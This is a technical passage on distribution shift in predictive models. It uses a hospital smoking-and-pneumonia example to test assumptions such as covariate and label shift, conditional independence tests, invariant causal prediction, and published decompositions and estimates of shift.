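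The rules for open and blocked paths determine when two variables must be independent, but not how strongly they are related when a path is open. In the smoking example, X and E are already related through poverty before we condition on Y. Once we know whether a patient has pneumonia, we have a good idea of whether they are poor, so knowing whether they smoke adds little information about which hospital they came from. Conditioning on Y therefore reduces the dependence through poverty by more than the newly opened path adds.

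The difference can also have the opposite sign. In the frailty example, again with equally likely hospitals, I(X; Y|E) is about 0.064 nats and I(X; Y) is about 0.057 nats. In this example, the left-hand inequality holds but the right-hand one fails.

The proposition remained in the later version of the paper, published in January 2026 for the International Conference on Learning Representations. Reddy and colleagues still say in the abstract that they prove the need for domain-specific relations. The slides for *When Shifts Happen*, by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, give the same inequalities and equality, now labelled Theorem 2. The slides describe U as continuous, but the counterexample still holds. If U is a patient's exact income, and income affects smoking and pneumonia only through whether it is below the poverty line, the observed distributions are the same as before.

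A follow-up, *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Reddy, Verma and colleagues, 2026), also starts from the equality. It argues that boosting, which builds a strong model by adding many weak ones, performs well because it implicitly finds environments that are robust to hidden confounding. That the equality fails doesn't refute this explanation, but any step that uses the equality needs a different justification.

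Even if the proposition were true, it would not show that a model needs a separate relation for each domain. In Reddy and colleagues' setup, the prediction depends only on the inputs, and no function of the inputs can contain more information about the label than the inputs do. The pooled P(Y|X) reaches that maximum, and ERM estimates it with enough data and a flexible enough model. Keeping all the information in X also maximizes I(Φ; Y|E), without giving the model the patient's hospital as an input. Another weakness of predictive information, which Reddy and colleagues acknowledge, is that a binary classifier that is always wrong scores as highly as one that is always right.

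A simpler argument for domain-specific relations is that knowing a patient's hospital can add information about the label. The inputs and hospital together provide I(X, E; Y) nats, which exceeds I(X; Y) by exactly the concept shift term, I(Y; E|X). In the smoking example, the total rises from 0.142 to 0.165 nats. This gain is available only at hospitals with labels, and it doesn't help engineers choose which relation to use at a new one.

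Under a latent shift, the engineers may be able to work out a smoker's risk of pneumonia at a new hospital without a record of poverty or an estimate of its effects. Suppose they have labelled data from A and B, and hospital D differs from them only in its share of poor patients. In each hospital, the probability of any combination of smoking and pneumonia is a weighted average of its probabilities among poor patients and among the others, so D's distribution lies on the straight line through A's and B's. If 38 percent of D's patients smoke, D is halfway between A, where 50 percent smoke, and B, where 26 percent do. The share of D's patients who smoke and have pneumonia is therefore halfway between 39 and 12.6 percent, or 25.8 percent, and a smoker's risk is 0.258/0.38, or about 68 percent.

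With more than two hidden groups, this method would need more labelled hospitals and more informative inputs. Its users would also have to know that only P(U) had changed. Hospital C has the same share of smokers as A, so the method would give C's smokers A's risk of 78 percent instead of the correct 60 percent.

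## What data can and cannot verify

Estimating a new hospital's risk from the line through A and B works only if nothing but the share of poor patients has changed. At hospital C the estimate was wrong by 18 percentage points, and C's unlabelled records did not reveal the error. The records engineers have determine how much of an assumption they can check.

### Source data alone

With records from A only, the engineers can't test any claim about B. Covariate shift, label shift and a missing arrow from E are all assumptions about two distributions, and A's records come from only one of them.

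Users can ask what would happen under a change that they specify. For example, a user can set a group size, and the method of Subbaswamy and colleagues searches for the group of patients of that size on whom a model does worst.

Suppose 80 percent of A's patients are young, and half the patients of each age have had a certain blood test. The model errs on 5 percent of young patients with the test and 20 percent of those without it. For old patients, the rates are 10 and 40 percent. The overall error rate is 15 percent. With the mix of ages held fixed, the worst half of the data is the patients without the test, and their error rate is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 24 percent. So if B differs only in how often doctors order the test, and these four error rates stay the same, the model can't err on more than 24 percent of B's patients. We can't tell from A's records whether B differs only in that way.

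### Unlabelled target data

Once B sends its patients' inputs, the engineers can test whether P(X) has changed. A permutation test pools the records, shuffles the hospital names many times, and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. If P(X) is the same at both hospitals, the real grouping is statistically equivalent to a shuffled one, so the false-alarm rate is correct at any sample size. With 100 patients from each hospital, the change in smoking from 50 to 26 percent is easy to detect, at about three and a half standard errors.

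No set of unlabelled records can refute covariate shift, however, because any distribution of inputs at B is compatible with A's P(Y|X). Label shift is more restrictive. If P(X|Y) is fixed, B's inputs must be a mixture of A's ill and healthy patients:

q(x) = π p(x|Y=1) + (1 − π) p(x|Y=0), for some π between 0 and 1.

At hospital A, 78 percent of ill patients and 22 percent of healthy ones smoke, so under label shift the share of smokers at any other hospital must lie between 22 and 78 percent. A hospital where 15 percent smoke would refute the assumption, and Black Box Shift Estimation would estimate its prevalence at −12.5 percent. A slightly negative estimate may be sampling error, but one this far below zero in a large sample means that P(X|Y) has changed. The share of smokers at hospital B, 26 percent, is within the range even though label shift is false there.

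The check becomes stricter when the inputs take more values. Suppose X-rays show no opacity, a faint one or a dense one. At hospital A, 30 percent of ill patients have a faint opacity and 50 percent a dense one, compared with 8 and 2 percent of healthy patients. If 26 percent of another hospital's patients have a dense opacity, label shift implies that half of its patients are ill, so 19 percent should have a faint opacity. If 30 percent do, no prevalence fits both figures.

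The engineers can also check some fairness properties without labels. Schrouff and colleagues list conditions under which a gap between demographic groups carries over to a new domain. A gap in average predictions carries over if the inputs have the same distribution within each group at both hospitals, which the engineers can test if B records the groups. For a gap in error rates among ill or among healthy patients, the inputs must have the same distribution within each combination of group and label, and testing this requires labels from B.

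### Forty labelled smokers

Suppose B now confirms some diagnoses. Covariate shift implies that smokers in B have the same risk as smokers in A. Label shift implies a prevalence of 7.1 percent in B, from which Bayes' rule gives the risk for each group.

| Share with pneumonia at B | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted under covariate shift | 78% | 22% |
| Predicted under label shift | 21% | 2% |
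| Actual | 48.5% | 11.6% |

Among 40 smokers, the expected number of ill patients is 31 under covariate shift, 9 under label shift, and 19 under the true risk. Any count from 15 to 25 rejects both assumptions at the 5 percent level, and under the true risk the count falls in that range about 91 percent of the time. With only 10 smokers, the engineers would fail to reject covariate shift about 58 percent of the time, so a nonsignificant result from so few patients is weak evidence that nothing changed.

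They may pick smokers deliberately, since the question is about risk among smokers. A random sample would need about 154 patients to include 40 smokers. But they must not pick patients by diagnosis, because that changes the share who are ill. They also need a good estimate of the share of B's patients who smoke. Under label shift, the predicted risk for smokers is 21 percent if that share is 26 percent, but 26 percent if the share is 27 percent.

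Rejecting both pure types doesn't establish that there is a hidden confounder. Suppose poverty plays no role, and B has fewer smokers and a stricter definition of pneumonia, which excludes 38 percent of the smokers and 47 percent of the non-smokers whom A would have diagnosed. Every number in B's records would be the same. The graph would then have arrows from E to X and Y, but no U.

The two explanations lead to different predictions of a smoker's risk at the next hospital, D, where 38 percent of patients smoke. If poverty changed, the risk is 68 percent. If the definition of pneumonia changed, the risk is 78 percent under A's definition and 48.5 percent under B's.

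Labelled records from a third hospital, C, can rule out the version of the poverty explanation in which hospitals differ only in their proportions of two hidden groups. In that version, every hospital's joint distribution of smoking and pneumonia lies on the line through those of A and B. Half the patients at C smoke, as at A, but 30 percent of all patients at C are smokers with pneumonia, compared with 39 percent at A, so C is off the line. A hidden variable with more groups is still possible, because four groups, one for each combination of smoking and pneumonia, could reproduce any change.

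### Why the test is hard with continuous inputs

To test the covariate shift assumption with labelled data from both hospitals, the engineers must test whether Y is independent of E given X. If X is binary, such as smoking status, they can compare smokers across the two hospitals, then do the same for non-smokers. They can't compare patients this way if X is a blood value with enough decimal places, because no two patients have the same value.

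*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves a limit on tests of whether Y and E are independent given a continuous X. If a test's false-alarm rate is at most 5 percent for every distribution of this kind in which the independence holds, then its chance of detecting any real dependence is also at most 5 percent, however large the sample. This is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting independence at random 5 percent of the time.

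The earlier blood marker example helps to explain why. P(Y|X) was the same at both hospitals, even if all of B's patients were ill and none of A's were, because the exact marker level identified each patient's hospital. For any real change in P(Y|X), one can construct many distributions in which P(Y|X) has not changed but distant decimal places of the marker level identify the hospital. If one of these distributions is picked at random, a sample from it looks almost exactly like a sample in which P(Y|X) really changed. A test that detects the real change must therefore raise false alarms on some of the constructed distributions.

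Shah and Peters treat each patient's hospital as random. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024) prove the same result in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* for the usual case, where the number of patients from each hospital is fixed in advance. A permutation test can't help, because shuffling the hospital names would also remove the difference in P(X), which covariate shift allows.

Nobody believes that the ninth decimal place of a blood value determines who is ill. But ruling that out is an assumption, typically that risk changes smoothly with the inputs, and every usable test depends on something of the sort. Shah and Peters propose the generalised covariance measure, which needs only two reasonably good regressions:

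1. Predict the label from X, and record each patient's residual (the actual value minus the prediction).
2. Predict the hospital, coded 0 or 1, from X, and record those residuals too.
3. Multiply each patient's two residuals and test whether the products average zero.

If Y is independent of E given X, the average should be close to zero. The false-alarm rate is correct in large samples if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of patients. The method can miss a change that averages out, for example if B's risk is higher than A's for young patients and lower for old ones.

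Lee and colleagues describe another approach. The engineers apply importance weights to one hospital's records so that its input distribution matches the other's, and then compare the joint distributions of inputs and labels. If the weights are right, any remaining difference must come from P(Y|X).

Lee and colleagues showed how much that proviso matters by simulating data with ten inputs and adding 0.5 to the second group's labels. In one version, the inputs were normally distributed with different means in the two groups, so the weights had no upper limit. In the other, they cut the inputs off at ±0.5, which kept the weights bounded. At the largest sample size, 2,000, one test based on weights detected the change in every run with bounded weights but in only 9.4 percent of runs with unbounded ones. The generalised covariance measure detected it in 93 percent of runs with bounded weights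 and 70 percent with unbounded ones. No test was best in all three scenarios, and at a sample size of 200 some gave far too many false alarms. One had a false alarm rate of 17 percent instead of the intended 5.

### Invariant causal prediction

Engineers with labelled records from several hospitals can test whether a predictor is stable across them, even without a graph. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn this into a method for finding the direct causes of the label:

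1. List every subset of the inputs, including the empty set.
2. For each subset, test whether the distribution of Y given those inputs is the same in every domain. In the linear version, this means the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors.
3. Keep every subset that passes.
4. Return the inputs that appear in all of the subsets kept.

Suppose smoking causes pneumonia and pneumonia causes opacities, with no confounder. Half the patients at hospital F smoke, compared with a fifth at hospital G, and G's scanner gives twice as many false positives as F's. The risks and detection rates are the same as in the earlier scanner example.

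| Inputs in the subset | Chance of pneumonia for | F | G | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any patient | 20% | 14% | Fails |
| Smoking | Smokers | 30% | 30% | Passes |
| Opacity | Patients with an opacity | 67% | 39% | Fails |
| Both | Smokers with an opacity | 77% | 63% | Fails |

The risk for non-smokers is also the same at F and G, so only smoking passes, and the method correctly returns it. If the set of direct causes is stable, a test at the 5 percent level keeps it at least 95 percent of the time. When it does, any variable that appears in every kept subset is a direct cause, so the method returns a false cause at most 5 percent of the time. The method may still miss real causes. If half the patients smoked at both hospitals, for example, the empty set would also pass, and the method would return nothing.

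The user needs to know that nothing has intervened on the label, but not what differs between the domains. Peters and colleagues apply the method to experiments in which biologists switched off individual genes. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in these experiments than in untreated cells. But given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the distribution of YMR321C's activity did not differ significantly between the two, so YPL273W is a plausible cause of changes in YMR321C.

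Peters and colleagues mainly assume that there are no hidden confounders, and they explicitly exclude interventions on one. The smoking and poverty example breaks these conditions, and what the method returns depends on which hospitals supply the data:

- With data from A and B, where only the share of poor patients differs, both subsets fail, since P(Y) and P(Y|X) both differ. The failure tells the engineers that an assumption is wrong but not which one.
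- With data from A and C, where only the link between poverty and smoking differs, the empty set passes because half the patients are ill at both hospitals. Smoking fails, so the method returns nothing, even though smoking does cause pneumonia.
- Suppose A and B also record whether patients live in subsidized housing, and exactly the poor ones do. The risk given housing is the same at both hospitals, and so is the risk given housing and smoking. Housing is the only input in both subsets, so the method names it as a direct cause and leaves out smoking.

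The housing result is wrong about causes but useful for prediction, since housing is a stable predictor across A and B. It would remain stable only as long as housing tracked poverty.

Passing the test in the hospitals seen so far doesn't guarantee stability in the next one, because a test across domains can reveal only the mechanisms that differ among those domains. With data from only A and C, the engineers might conclude that a constant prediction of 50 percent is safe, but the prevalence at B is 21.2 percent. Similarly, if F and G had used the same scanner, a model using both smoking and opacity would have passed, and an engineer who wanted the most accurate model that passed would have chosen it. That model would fail at the first hospital with a different scanner.

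### Different graphs for the same records

A correct causal graph might establish stability in a new domain where tests can't, but data alone are rarely enough to confirm that a graph is correct. For two variables, the graphs X → Y, Y → X and X ← U → Y, where U is hidden, can each produce any joint distribution of X and Y. The first two can because P(X, Y) always factorizes as both P(X)P(Y | X) and P(Y)P(X | Y). The third can because a hidden variable with enough values can account for the whole association.

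In A's records, half the patients smoke, and 78 percent of smokers and 22 percent of non-smokers are ill. Each of the following graphs reproduces these figures exactly, but they imply different outcomes if someone made every patient smoke.

| Graph | Numbers that reproduce A's records | P(Y=1\|do(X=1)) |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y | Smoking raises the risk from 22% to 78% | 78% |
| Y → X | 78% of ill patients and 22% of healthy ones smoke | 50% |
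| X ← U → Y | Half are poor; 87.4% of the poor smoke and 87.4% are ill, against 12.6% of the others for each | 50% |
| X ← U → Y, with X → Y | The original example | 60% |

More records from A wouldn't help to choose between the graphs, because the graphs all fit those records equally well. Records from B rule out some graphs but don't determine the direction of the arrow between X and Y. E → X → Y requires P(Y|X) to be the same in A and B, and E → Y → X requires P(X|Y) to be the same, but both differ. If E points to both X and Y, the records fit an arrow in either direction between them.

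Further variables can help if we assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the graph's blocked paths require it, and never because two effects happen to cancel. Suppose the records include the local price of tobacco and whether a patient's parents smoked, and these are unrelated in the general population but related among people with the same smoking status. Under faithfulness, smoking must be a collider between them, so it isn't a cause of either. Suppose also that neither is related to pneumonia once smoking is known. Then smoking causes pneumonia, and the two have no hidden common cause. If they had one, conditioning on smoking would open the path price → smoking ← U → pneumonia, and price and pneumonia would be related.

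Discovery algorithms apply this kind of reasoning to every pair of variables. The best known that allows hidden common causes is Fast Causal Inference. It starts with an edge between every two variables and removes an edge when conditioning on some set of other variables makes the two independent. It then adds arrowheads where the independences require them and marks the remaining ends as undetermined.

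When poverty is a hidden confounder, tobacco price and pneumonia remain related whether or not one conditions on smoking. The algorithm therefore keeps the edge between price and pneumonia, and leaves both ends of the edge between smoking and pneumonia undetermined. Smoking might cause pneumonia, pneumonia might cause smoking, or something hidden might cause both. The records are also compatible with an effect of tobacco prices on pneumonia that doesn't go through smoking. The algorithm can rule out a hidden confounder in favourable cases, but here it can't show that there is one.

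The domain variable can play the same role as tobacco price, since a patient's smoking doesn't determine how hospitals differ. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh et al., 2021) uses such a joint graph of domains and variables and also assumes faithfulness. If Y depends on E but is independent of E given X, the graph must be E → X → Y. This independence doesn't hold between A and B, so the arrow between smoking and pneumonia stays undetermined.

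The faithfulness assumption can be false. Hospitals A and C have the same share of smokers and the same share of ill patients, so E is independent of X and independent of Y. An algorithm that tests these pairs would remove both edges from E, which implies that the hospitals don't differ, although a smoker's risk is 78 percent at A and 60 percent at C. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) points out that the output of causal discovery is difficult to validate with the data at hand.

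### Testing the mechanisms in a supplied graph

Schrouff and colleagues take the graph as given and use data to decide where the arrows from E go. For each variable in the graph, they test whether its distribution given its parents is the same in both domains. The procedure needs a small labelled sample from the target:

1. Set aside part of the data from each domain, and use it to train a classifier that predicts the domain from the variable's parents.
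2. Use the classifier to weight the remaining cases so that the parents have the same distribution in both domains.
3. Compare the variable's weighted average between the domains, and repeat this on many random resamples of the data.
4. If the averages differ significantly, add an arrow from E to the variable.

A variable without parents needs no weights. For an image, which has no useful average, the test compares the outputs of a model trained on the source data. Comparing random halves of one dataset gave a false-alarm rate close to the intended 5 percent. The test also identified the right arrows in the causal graph for a shift created by removing some younger patients with a particular skin condition.

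They then applied it to a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs, trained on 12,024 cases from the United States and tested on 1,843 from Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups grew from 1.05 to 12.86 percentage points. In the supplied graph, age and sex affect the condition, and all three affect the image. The tests found changes in every part of the graph. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44, compared with 40 in the United States. Three of the 27 label categories differed in frequency after adjustment for age and sex, and the images differed after adjustment for all three variables. For example, among women over 65 with one type of skin growth, the median number of photographs per case was 3 in the United States and 5 in Colombia.

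The second application predicts whether a patient will stay in intensive care for more than three days. The source was 17,641 patients in general units and the target 10,442 in cardiac units, from one medical centre in Boston. The distributions of age, sex, existing illnesses and treatments all differed between source and target, given each variable's parents in the causal graph. The tests found no significant change in laboratory results and vital signs, or in length of stay, given their parents. Schrouff and colleagues attribute the pattern to the reason for admission, which affects nearly everything and wasn't in their data. The reason for admission is a plausible hidden confounder, but this explanation comes from clinical knowledge, because the procedure can't test an unrecorded variable.

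The result also depends on the graph that the user supplies. For example, two hospitals might differ only in how common pneumonia is. Given the graph Y → X, the procedure compares P(Y) and P(X|Y) across the hospitals and adds one arrow, from E to Y. Given X → Y, it compares P(X) and P(Y|X). Both differ, so it adds two arrows. Each answer is correct for its graph. Preferring the graph that needs fewer arrows is only a rule of thumb, and it doesn't help with A and B in the poverty example, where both graphs need two.

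Finding no significant difference also doesn't show that a mechanism is stable, because the samples may be small and the test compares only averages. Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend using the test to find potential problems, but not to certify that a variable is safe to use.

### Concept shift without shared inputs

All of these tests compare labels for patients whom both hospitals could have seen. If A never treats anyone over 90, the tests can't show whether P(Y|X) differs for that group. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, argue that this question has no answer. P(Y|X=x) is defined as any function that gives the right probabilities when averaged over the distribution of X. Where A has no patients, changing the function's values doesn't affect those averages, so the values are arbitrary. If a tenth of B's patients are over 90, this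 arbitrary choice can change the average difference in risk between the hospitals, taken over B's patients, by up to 10 percentage points.

They propose a definition that compares similar patients instead of identical ones. It uses optimal transport, which pairs the patients of one hospital with those of the other so that the total distance between paired inputs is as small as possible. A small penalty, with weight β, spreads each patient's match over several others and makes the best pairing unique. The covariate shift is the minimum total of distance and penalty. The concept shift is the average distance between the label distributions of paired patients:

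S_concept = E[ W₁( p(Y|x_A), q(Y|x_B) ) ], averaged over the pairs (x_A, x_B).

Here W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, which for a yes-or-no label is the difference in risk. Both measures enter a bound on the target error:

target error ≤ source error + L_h L′ S_covariate + L S_concept.

L_h limits how fast the model's output can change with its input, while L and L′ limit how fast the loss can change with the label and the prediction. The bound applies to both classification and regression, and it allows patients with the same inputs to have different labels.

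The new concept shift is well defined, but it no longer measures only a change in P(Y|X). Suppose 26 percent of patients at B smoke, compared with 50 percent at A, and the risks are the same, so the shift is purely a covariate shift. Without the penalty, the best pairing matches smokers with smokers in 26 percent of pairs, non-smokers with non-smokers in 50 percent, and a smoker at A with a non-smoker at B in the other 24 percent. Risk differs by 56 percentage points within this last group of pairs, so S_concept is 0.24 × 0.56 = 0.13, although P(Y|X) hasn't changed. In the original example, where poverty changes, the value is 0.29. A positive value therefore doesn't rule out covariate shift.

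An earlier version of the paper, *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025), also defined a measure that compares the label distributions at the same x. The measure is zero under pure covariate shift, but its average is defined only if both hospitals have patients in the same regions of x.

The new measure is also hard to estimate, because the data contain one label per patient, not a risk. The estimate is therefore the average difference between the labels of paired patients. If every patient at two identical hospitals has a 50 percent risk, half of the pairs will have different labels, and the estimate will be 0.5 when the true value is 0. Chen and Xia prove that this bias is never negative, and that it is small when the inputs nearly determine the label. The inputs don't do so in the poverty example, where the estimate would be about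 0.45 instead of 0.29. The estimate of covariate shift is biased too, because two samples from the same distribution look far apart when there are many inputs. Chen and Xia correct for this by splitting each hospital's sample in half and using the distance between the halves to estimate how much of the measured shift is due to sampling.

Chen and Xia's main experiment uses about 9,000 mutations from 180 enzyme families, taken from a competition to predict how well enzymes withstand heat. They trained a small neural network on 60 families and calculated the bound for each of the other 120. The bounds mostly lay just above the actual errors, and concept shift made up a large part of them. They conclude that differences in P(Y|X) between families explain why thousands of participants struggled with the task. But label noise and distances between the families' inputs also increase the measure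 of concept shift, so the result doesn't isolate a change in P(Y|X). In addition, the 60 training families were the ones with the smallest error in a preliminary fit.

They calculated the bound on Colored MNIST and on PACS, a set of 9,991 images in several styles, from the models' internal features at regular points during training. The bound rose and fell with the test error on both datasets, although on PACS it was much higher than the error. In a synthetic task with ten inputs, it was tighter than an earlier bound by Zhao and colleagues when the shifts were large.

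Calculating the concept-shift term requires labelled target data. Engineers who have such data can estimate the model's error at B without a bound. The decomposition can still give a rough indication of whether the error comes from unfamiliar inputs or from different labels for similar inputs.

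## How measured distribution changes compare with the pure types

With labels from both hospitals, one can estimate how much of a model's extra error comes from a different mix of patients and how much from a change in P(Y|X). Researchers have done this with public datasets that have labels for every domain, mostly tables of survey, benefit and medical records.

### Splitting a drop in accuracy

A common tool is the decomposition that Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky proposed in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). It compares the two hospitals on a shared distribution of inputs, which gives weight only to kinds of patient that both of them see:

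s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Let R_A(x) and R_B(x) be the model's error rates at the two hospitals for patients with inputs x. The change in the overall error rate is the sum of three terms:

- E_s[R_A] − E_p[R_A], which replaces A's patients with the shared ones;
- E_s[R_B] − E_s[R_A], which keeps the shared patients and replaces A's labels with B's;
- E_q[R_B] − E_s[R_B], which replaces the shared patients with B's.

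The middle term is due to P(Y|X), and the other two are due to P(X). To estimate them, one trains a classifier to distinguish the two hospitals' records, as for importance weighting. If it gives a patient a probability c(x) of coming from B, a record from A gets the weight c(x) and a record from B gets 1 − c(x). These weights never exceed 1, but few records will have much weight if the hospitals barely overlap. Patients whom A never sees count toward the last term, because A has no labels for them to compare with B's.

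In the poverty example, the rule that smokers are ill and non-smokers are healthy is wrong for 22 percent of patients at both A and B. There is no drop in accuracy to explain, but the decomposition still gives nonzero terms.

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients at A | 50% | 50% |
| Share of patients at B | 26% | 74% |
| Share in the shared distribution | 36% | 64% |
| Error rate at A | 22% | 22% |
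| Error rate at B | 51.5% | 11.6% |

On the shared patients, the error rate is 22 percent with A's labels and 26.2 percent with B's, so the three terms are 0, +4.2 and −4.2 percentage points. The rule does worse at B on comparable patients, but B's larger share of non-smokers lowers the error rate by the same amount.

An average like this can hide a group for whom the model has become useless, such as B's smokers. *Who Experiences Large Model Decay and Why?* (Singh, 2025) therefore presents a method that tests whether a covariate or outcome shift has caused an unacceptable drop in performance for any subgroup and, if so, whether a change in a few specific variables explains the drop.

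The middle term can be large even when the process producing the label hasn't changed. Half the patients at each of A and C smoke, so the first and last terms are zero and the whole rise in error, from 22 to 40 percent, counts as a change in P(Y|X). But pneumonia arises the same way at both hospitals, and only the link between poverty and smoking differs.

The middle term also depends on what the hospitals record. If A and B had recorded poverty, the term would be zero, because the risk given smoking and poverty is the same at both hospitals, and the shift would be a pure covariate shift. For the same reason, an analysis that looks at one input at a time can find changes in P(Y|X) that disappear once it includes related inputs.

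### Label shift, concept shift or both

The results of two large 2023 comparisons of tabular data seem to conflict over which kind of shift matters. TableShift, a benchmark by Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, found that a model's loss of accuracy in a new domain was strongly related to the change in label frequencies. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, by Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong, found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common kind of shift in its data, although most research had concentrated on covariate shift.

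The same dataset can show a label shift when P(Y) is compared and a concept shift when P(Y|X) is compared, because a change in how common pneumonia is usually changes P(Y|X) as well. Neither comparison shows whether P(X|Y) stayed fixed. The engineers need to know this because, if it did, they can correct for the shift using only unlabelled records.

Liu and co-authors also recommended collecting further inputs that make P(Y|X) more stable, and Reddy and colleagues take up this recommendation. Recording poverty would be an example.

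Schrouff and colleagues tested each mechanism in a causal graph separately. In their skin-condition data, they found a compound shift, with changes in every part of the graph. Among women over 65, for example, eczema and psoriasis were more common in the American cases, while actinic keratosis and seborrheic dermatitis were more common in the Colombian ones. Label shift methods could handle such differences on their own, but the images had changed too.

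The shift in their intensive care data was also compound, and moving the model from the general to the cardiac units changed how it performed for different groups. The model under-served patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and over-served them in the cardiac ones, even though the largest accuracy gap between age groups stayed at about 7 percentage points. The gap between the sexes grew from 1 to 2.7 points.

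Shifts in text have been measured less often. Vaez-Ghaemi, Jia and Agrawal (2026), in *Interpreting Dataset Shift in Clinical Notes*, call them "vastly understudied" and offer a benchmark suite for medical notes. They argue that detecting a shift is not enough, because acting on it often requires knowing its type. Measuring the text alone also misses the unobserved part of a shift, which Lin and colleagues warn about.

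### Estimates for eight tabular datasets

Reddy and colleagues measured how much all four distributions differ across domains in eight datasets, using the domain splits of TableShift. The tasks include predicting hospital readmission, food stamp receipt, income and diabetes. For each distribution, they estimated a mutual information with the domain E, which is zero if the distribution is the same in every domain. For P(X|Y), it is I(X; E|Y). The last two columns below are sums that the paper doesn't include.

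| Dataset | P(X\|Y) | P(Y) | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | P(X\|Y) + P(Y) | P(X) + P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.107 | 0.068 | 0.097 | 2.032 | 0.175 | 2.129 |
| Food stamps | 0.126 | 0.030 | 0.108 | 2.118 | 0.156 | 2.226 |
| Income | 0.168 | 0.075 | 0.147 | 2.059 | 0.243 | 2.206 |
| Public health coverage | 0.231 | 0.412 | 0.222 | 1.945 | 0.643 | 2.167 |
| Unemployment | 0.117 | 0.019 | 0.114 | 2.010 | 0.136 | 2.124 |
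| Diabetes | 0.032 | 0.048 | 0.022 | 2.132 | 0.080 | 2.154 |
| Hypertension | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.037 | 1.883 | 0.273 | 1.920 |
| ASSISTments (online tutoring) | 0.293 | 0.260 | 0.306 | 0.367 | 0.553 | 0.673 |

The values in the table can't be right. They show a far larger change in P(Y|X) than any other change on seven of the eight datasets.

The labels are binary, so each has at most 1 bit (0.69 nats) of uncertainty, and knowing the domain can't remove more than that. The paper's appendix also gives 1 bit as the maximum for a binary variable. Seven of the concept shift values are close to 2, which is above this maximum.

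They also break the chain rule for mutual information, which requires

I(X; E|Y) + I(Y; E) = I(X; E) + I(Y; E|X).

Both sides measure how much information the inputs and label together give about the domain, so the last two columns of the table should match. For Readmission they are 0.175 and 2.129, and the second value exceeds the 1-bit maximum. The sums for ASSISTments are below that maximum, but they don't match either.

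The unemployment data allow a stricter check. In the paper's tuned runs, a neural network predicted unemployment correctly for 97.3 percent of people in the training domains and 96.0 percent in the target, so its error rate on an equal mix of the two is about 3.3 percent. Fano's inequality, which converts an error rate into a limit on the remaining uncertainty, then implies that the inputs leave at most 0.21 bits of uncertainty about the label. The concept shift can't exceed this limit, but the published value is 2.01.

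Reddy and colleagues repeated each estimate on ten random subsets of 40,000 records. The standard deviations were at most 0.006, and t-tests found every value significantly different from zero. These results show only that the estimates vary little between subsets. An estimator that is too high by 2 would also give values significantly different from zero, even if P(Y|X) had not changed.

The estimator is a plausible cause. The code released by Reddy and colleagues uses the NPEET library, whose main methods rely on distances between neighbouring data points. These methods suit continuous measurements, but a binary label gives thousands of records exactly the same value.

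Recalculating the concept shift column by subtraction gives 0.078 for Readmission, but this is right only if the other three columns are, and the label shift column also looks too high. On the diabetes data, the tuned IRM models had average accuracies of 42.54 percent in the training domains and 43.48 percent in the target, with standard deviations of 36.5 and 31.9 points over five random seeds. These figures are consistent with models that predict "no diabetes" for everyone with two of the seeds and "diabetes" for everyone with the other three, if 12.7 percent of people in the training domains and 17.4 percent in the target have diabetes.

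If E separates only the training domains from the target, those two rates give a label shift of about 0.003 bits, compared with 0.048 in the table. Dividing the data into more domains would raise the figure, but to reach 0.048, the diabetes rates would have to vary between domains with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points around an average of 15 percent.

So the table doesn't establish how large any of the four changes is, or which is largest. The results of Liu and co-authors still make it likely that P(Y|X) often changes in such data, but this table adds little support.

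### Four changes and a hidden confounder

Reddy and colleagues infer from the table that hidden confounding shifts are present in the real datasets. Even perfect estimates wouldn't support that inference, because any two ordinary changes at once can move all four distributions, just as a change in P(U) can. In the earlier example, fewer smokers and a stricter definition of pneumonia produced exactly the same records as a fall in poverty.

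Their food stamp example has such an explanation. They point out that states have different eligibility rules, so the same household may qualify in one state and not in another. An arrow from E to Y represents this difference, without any variable that affects both the inputs and Y. If household incomes also differ between states, all four distributions change.

They also asked GPT-4o, a language model, to list possible hidden confounders for several datasets. For the food stamps dataset, these included each state's economic policies, which could influence both household income and who receives the benefit. Such a list can help someone draw a causal graph, but it isn't evidence about the data.

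Confounding may still be present, since a few dozen survey answers probably don't capture everything that affects both a household's income and its use of benefits. But the four measurements look the same with and without confounding.

### Ordinary training against methods built for shift

The same experiments compare ERM with three methods designed for distribution shift. The two models trained with ERM are XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic neural network. The main results are averages over eight datasets and five random choices of training settings. The tuned results cover five datasets and use the setting, out of 100, with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. Accuracies are in percent.

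| Method | Training domains, untuned | Target, untuned | Training domains, tuned | Target, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.2 | 77.0 | – | – |
| MLP | 83.6 | 73.3 | 83.7 | 80.9 |
| Group DRO | 78.4 | 72.3 | 82.5 | 79.6 |
| IRM | 71.2 | 64.9 | 67.7 | 65.5 |
| V-REx | 59.7 | 63.1 | – | – |

ERM does better in both sets of runs. Tuned Group DRO is only 1.3 points behind the MLP on the target on average, and about two thirds of that gap comes from Readmission, where it trails by 4.2 points. On the unemployment data, Group DRO is slightly ahead.

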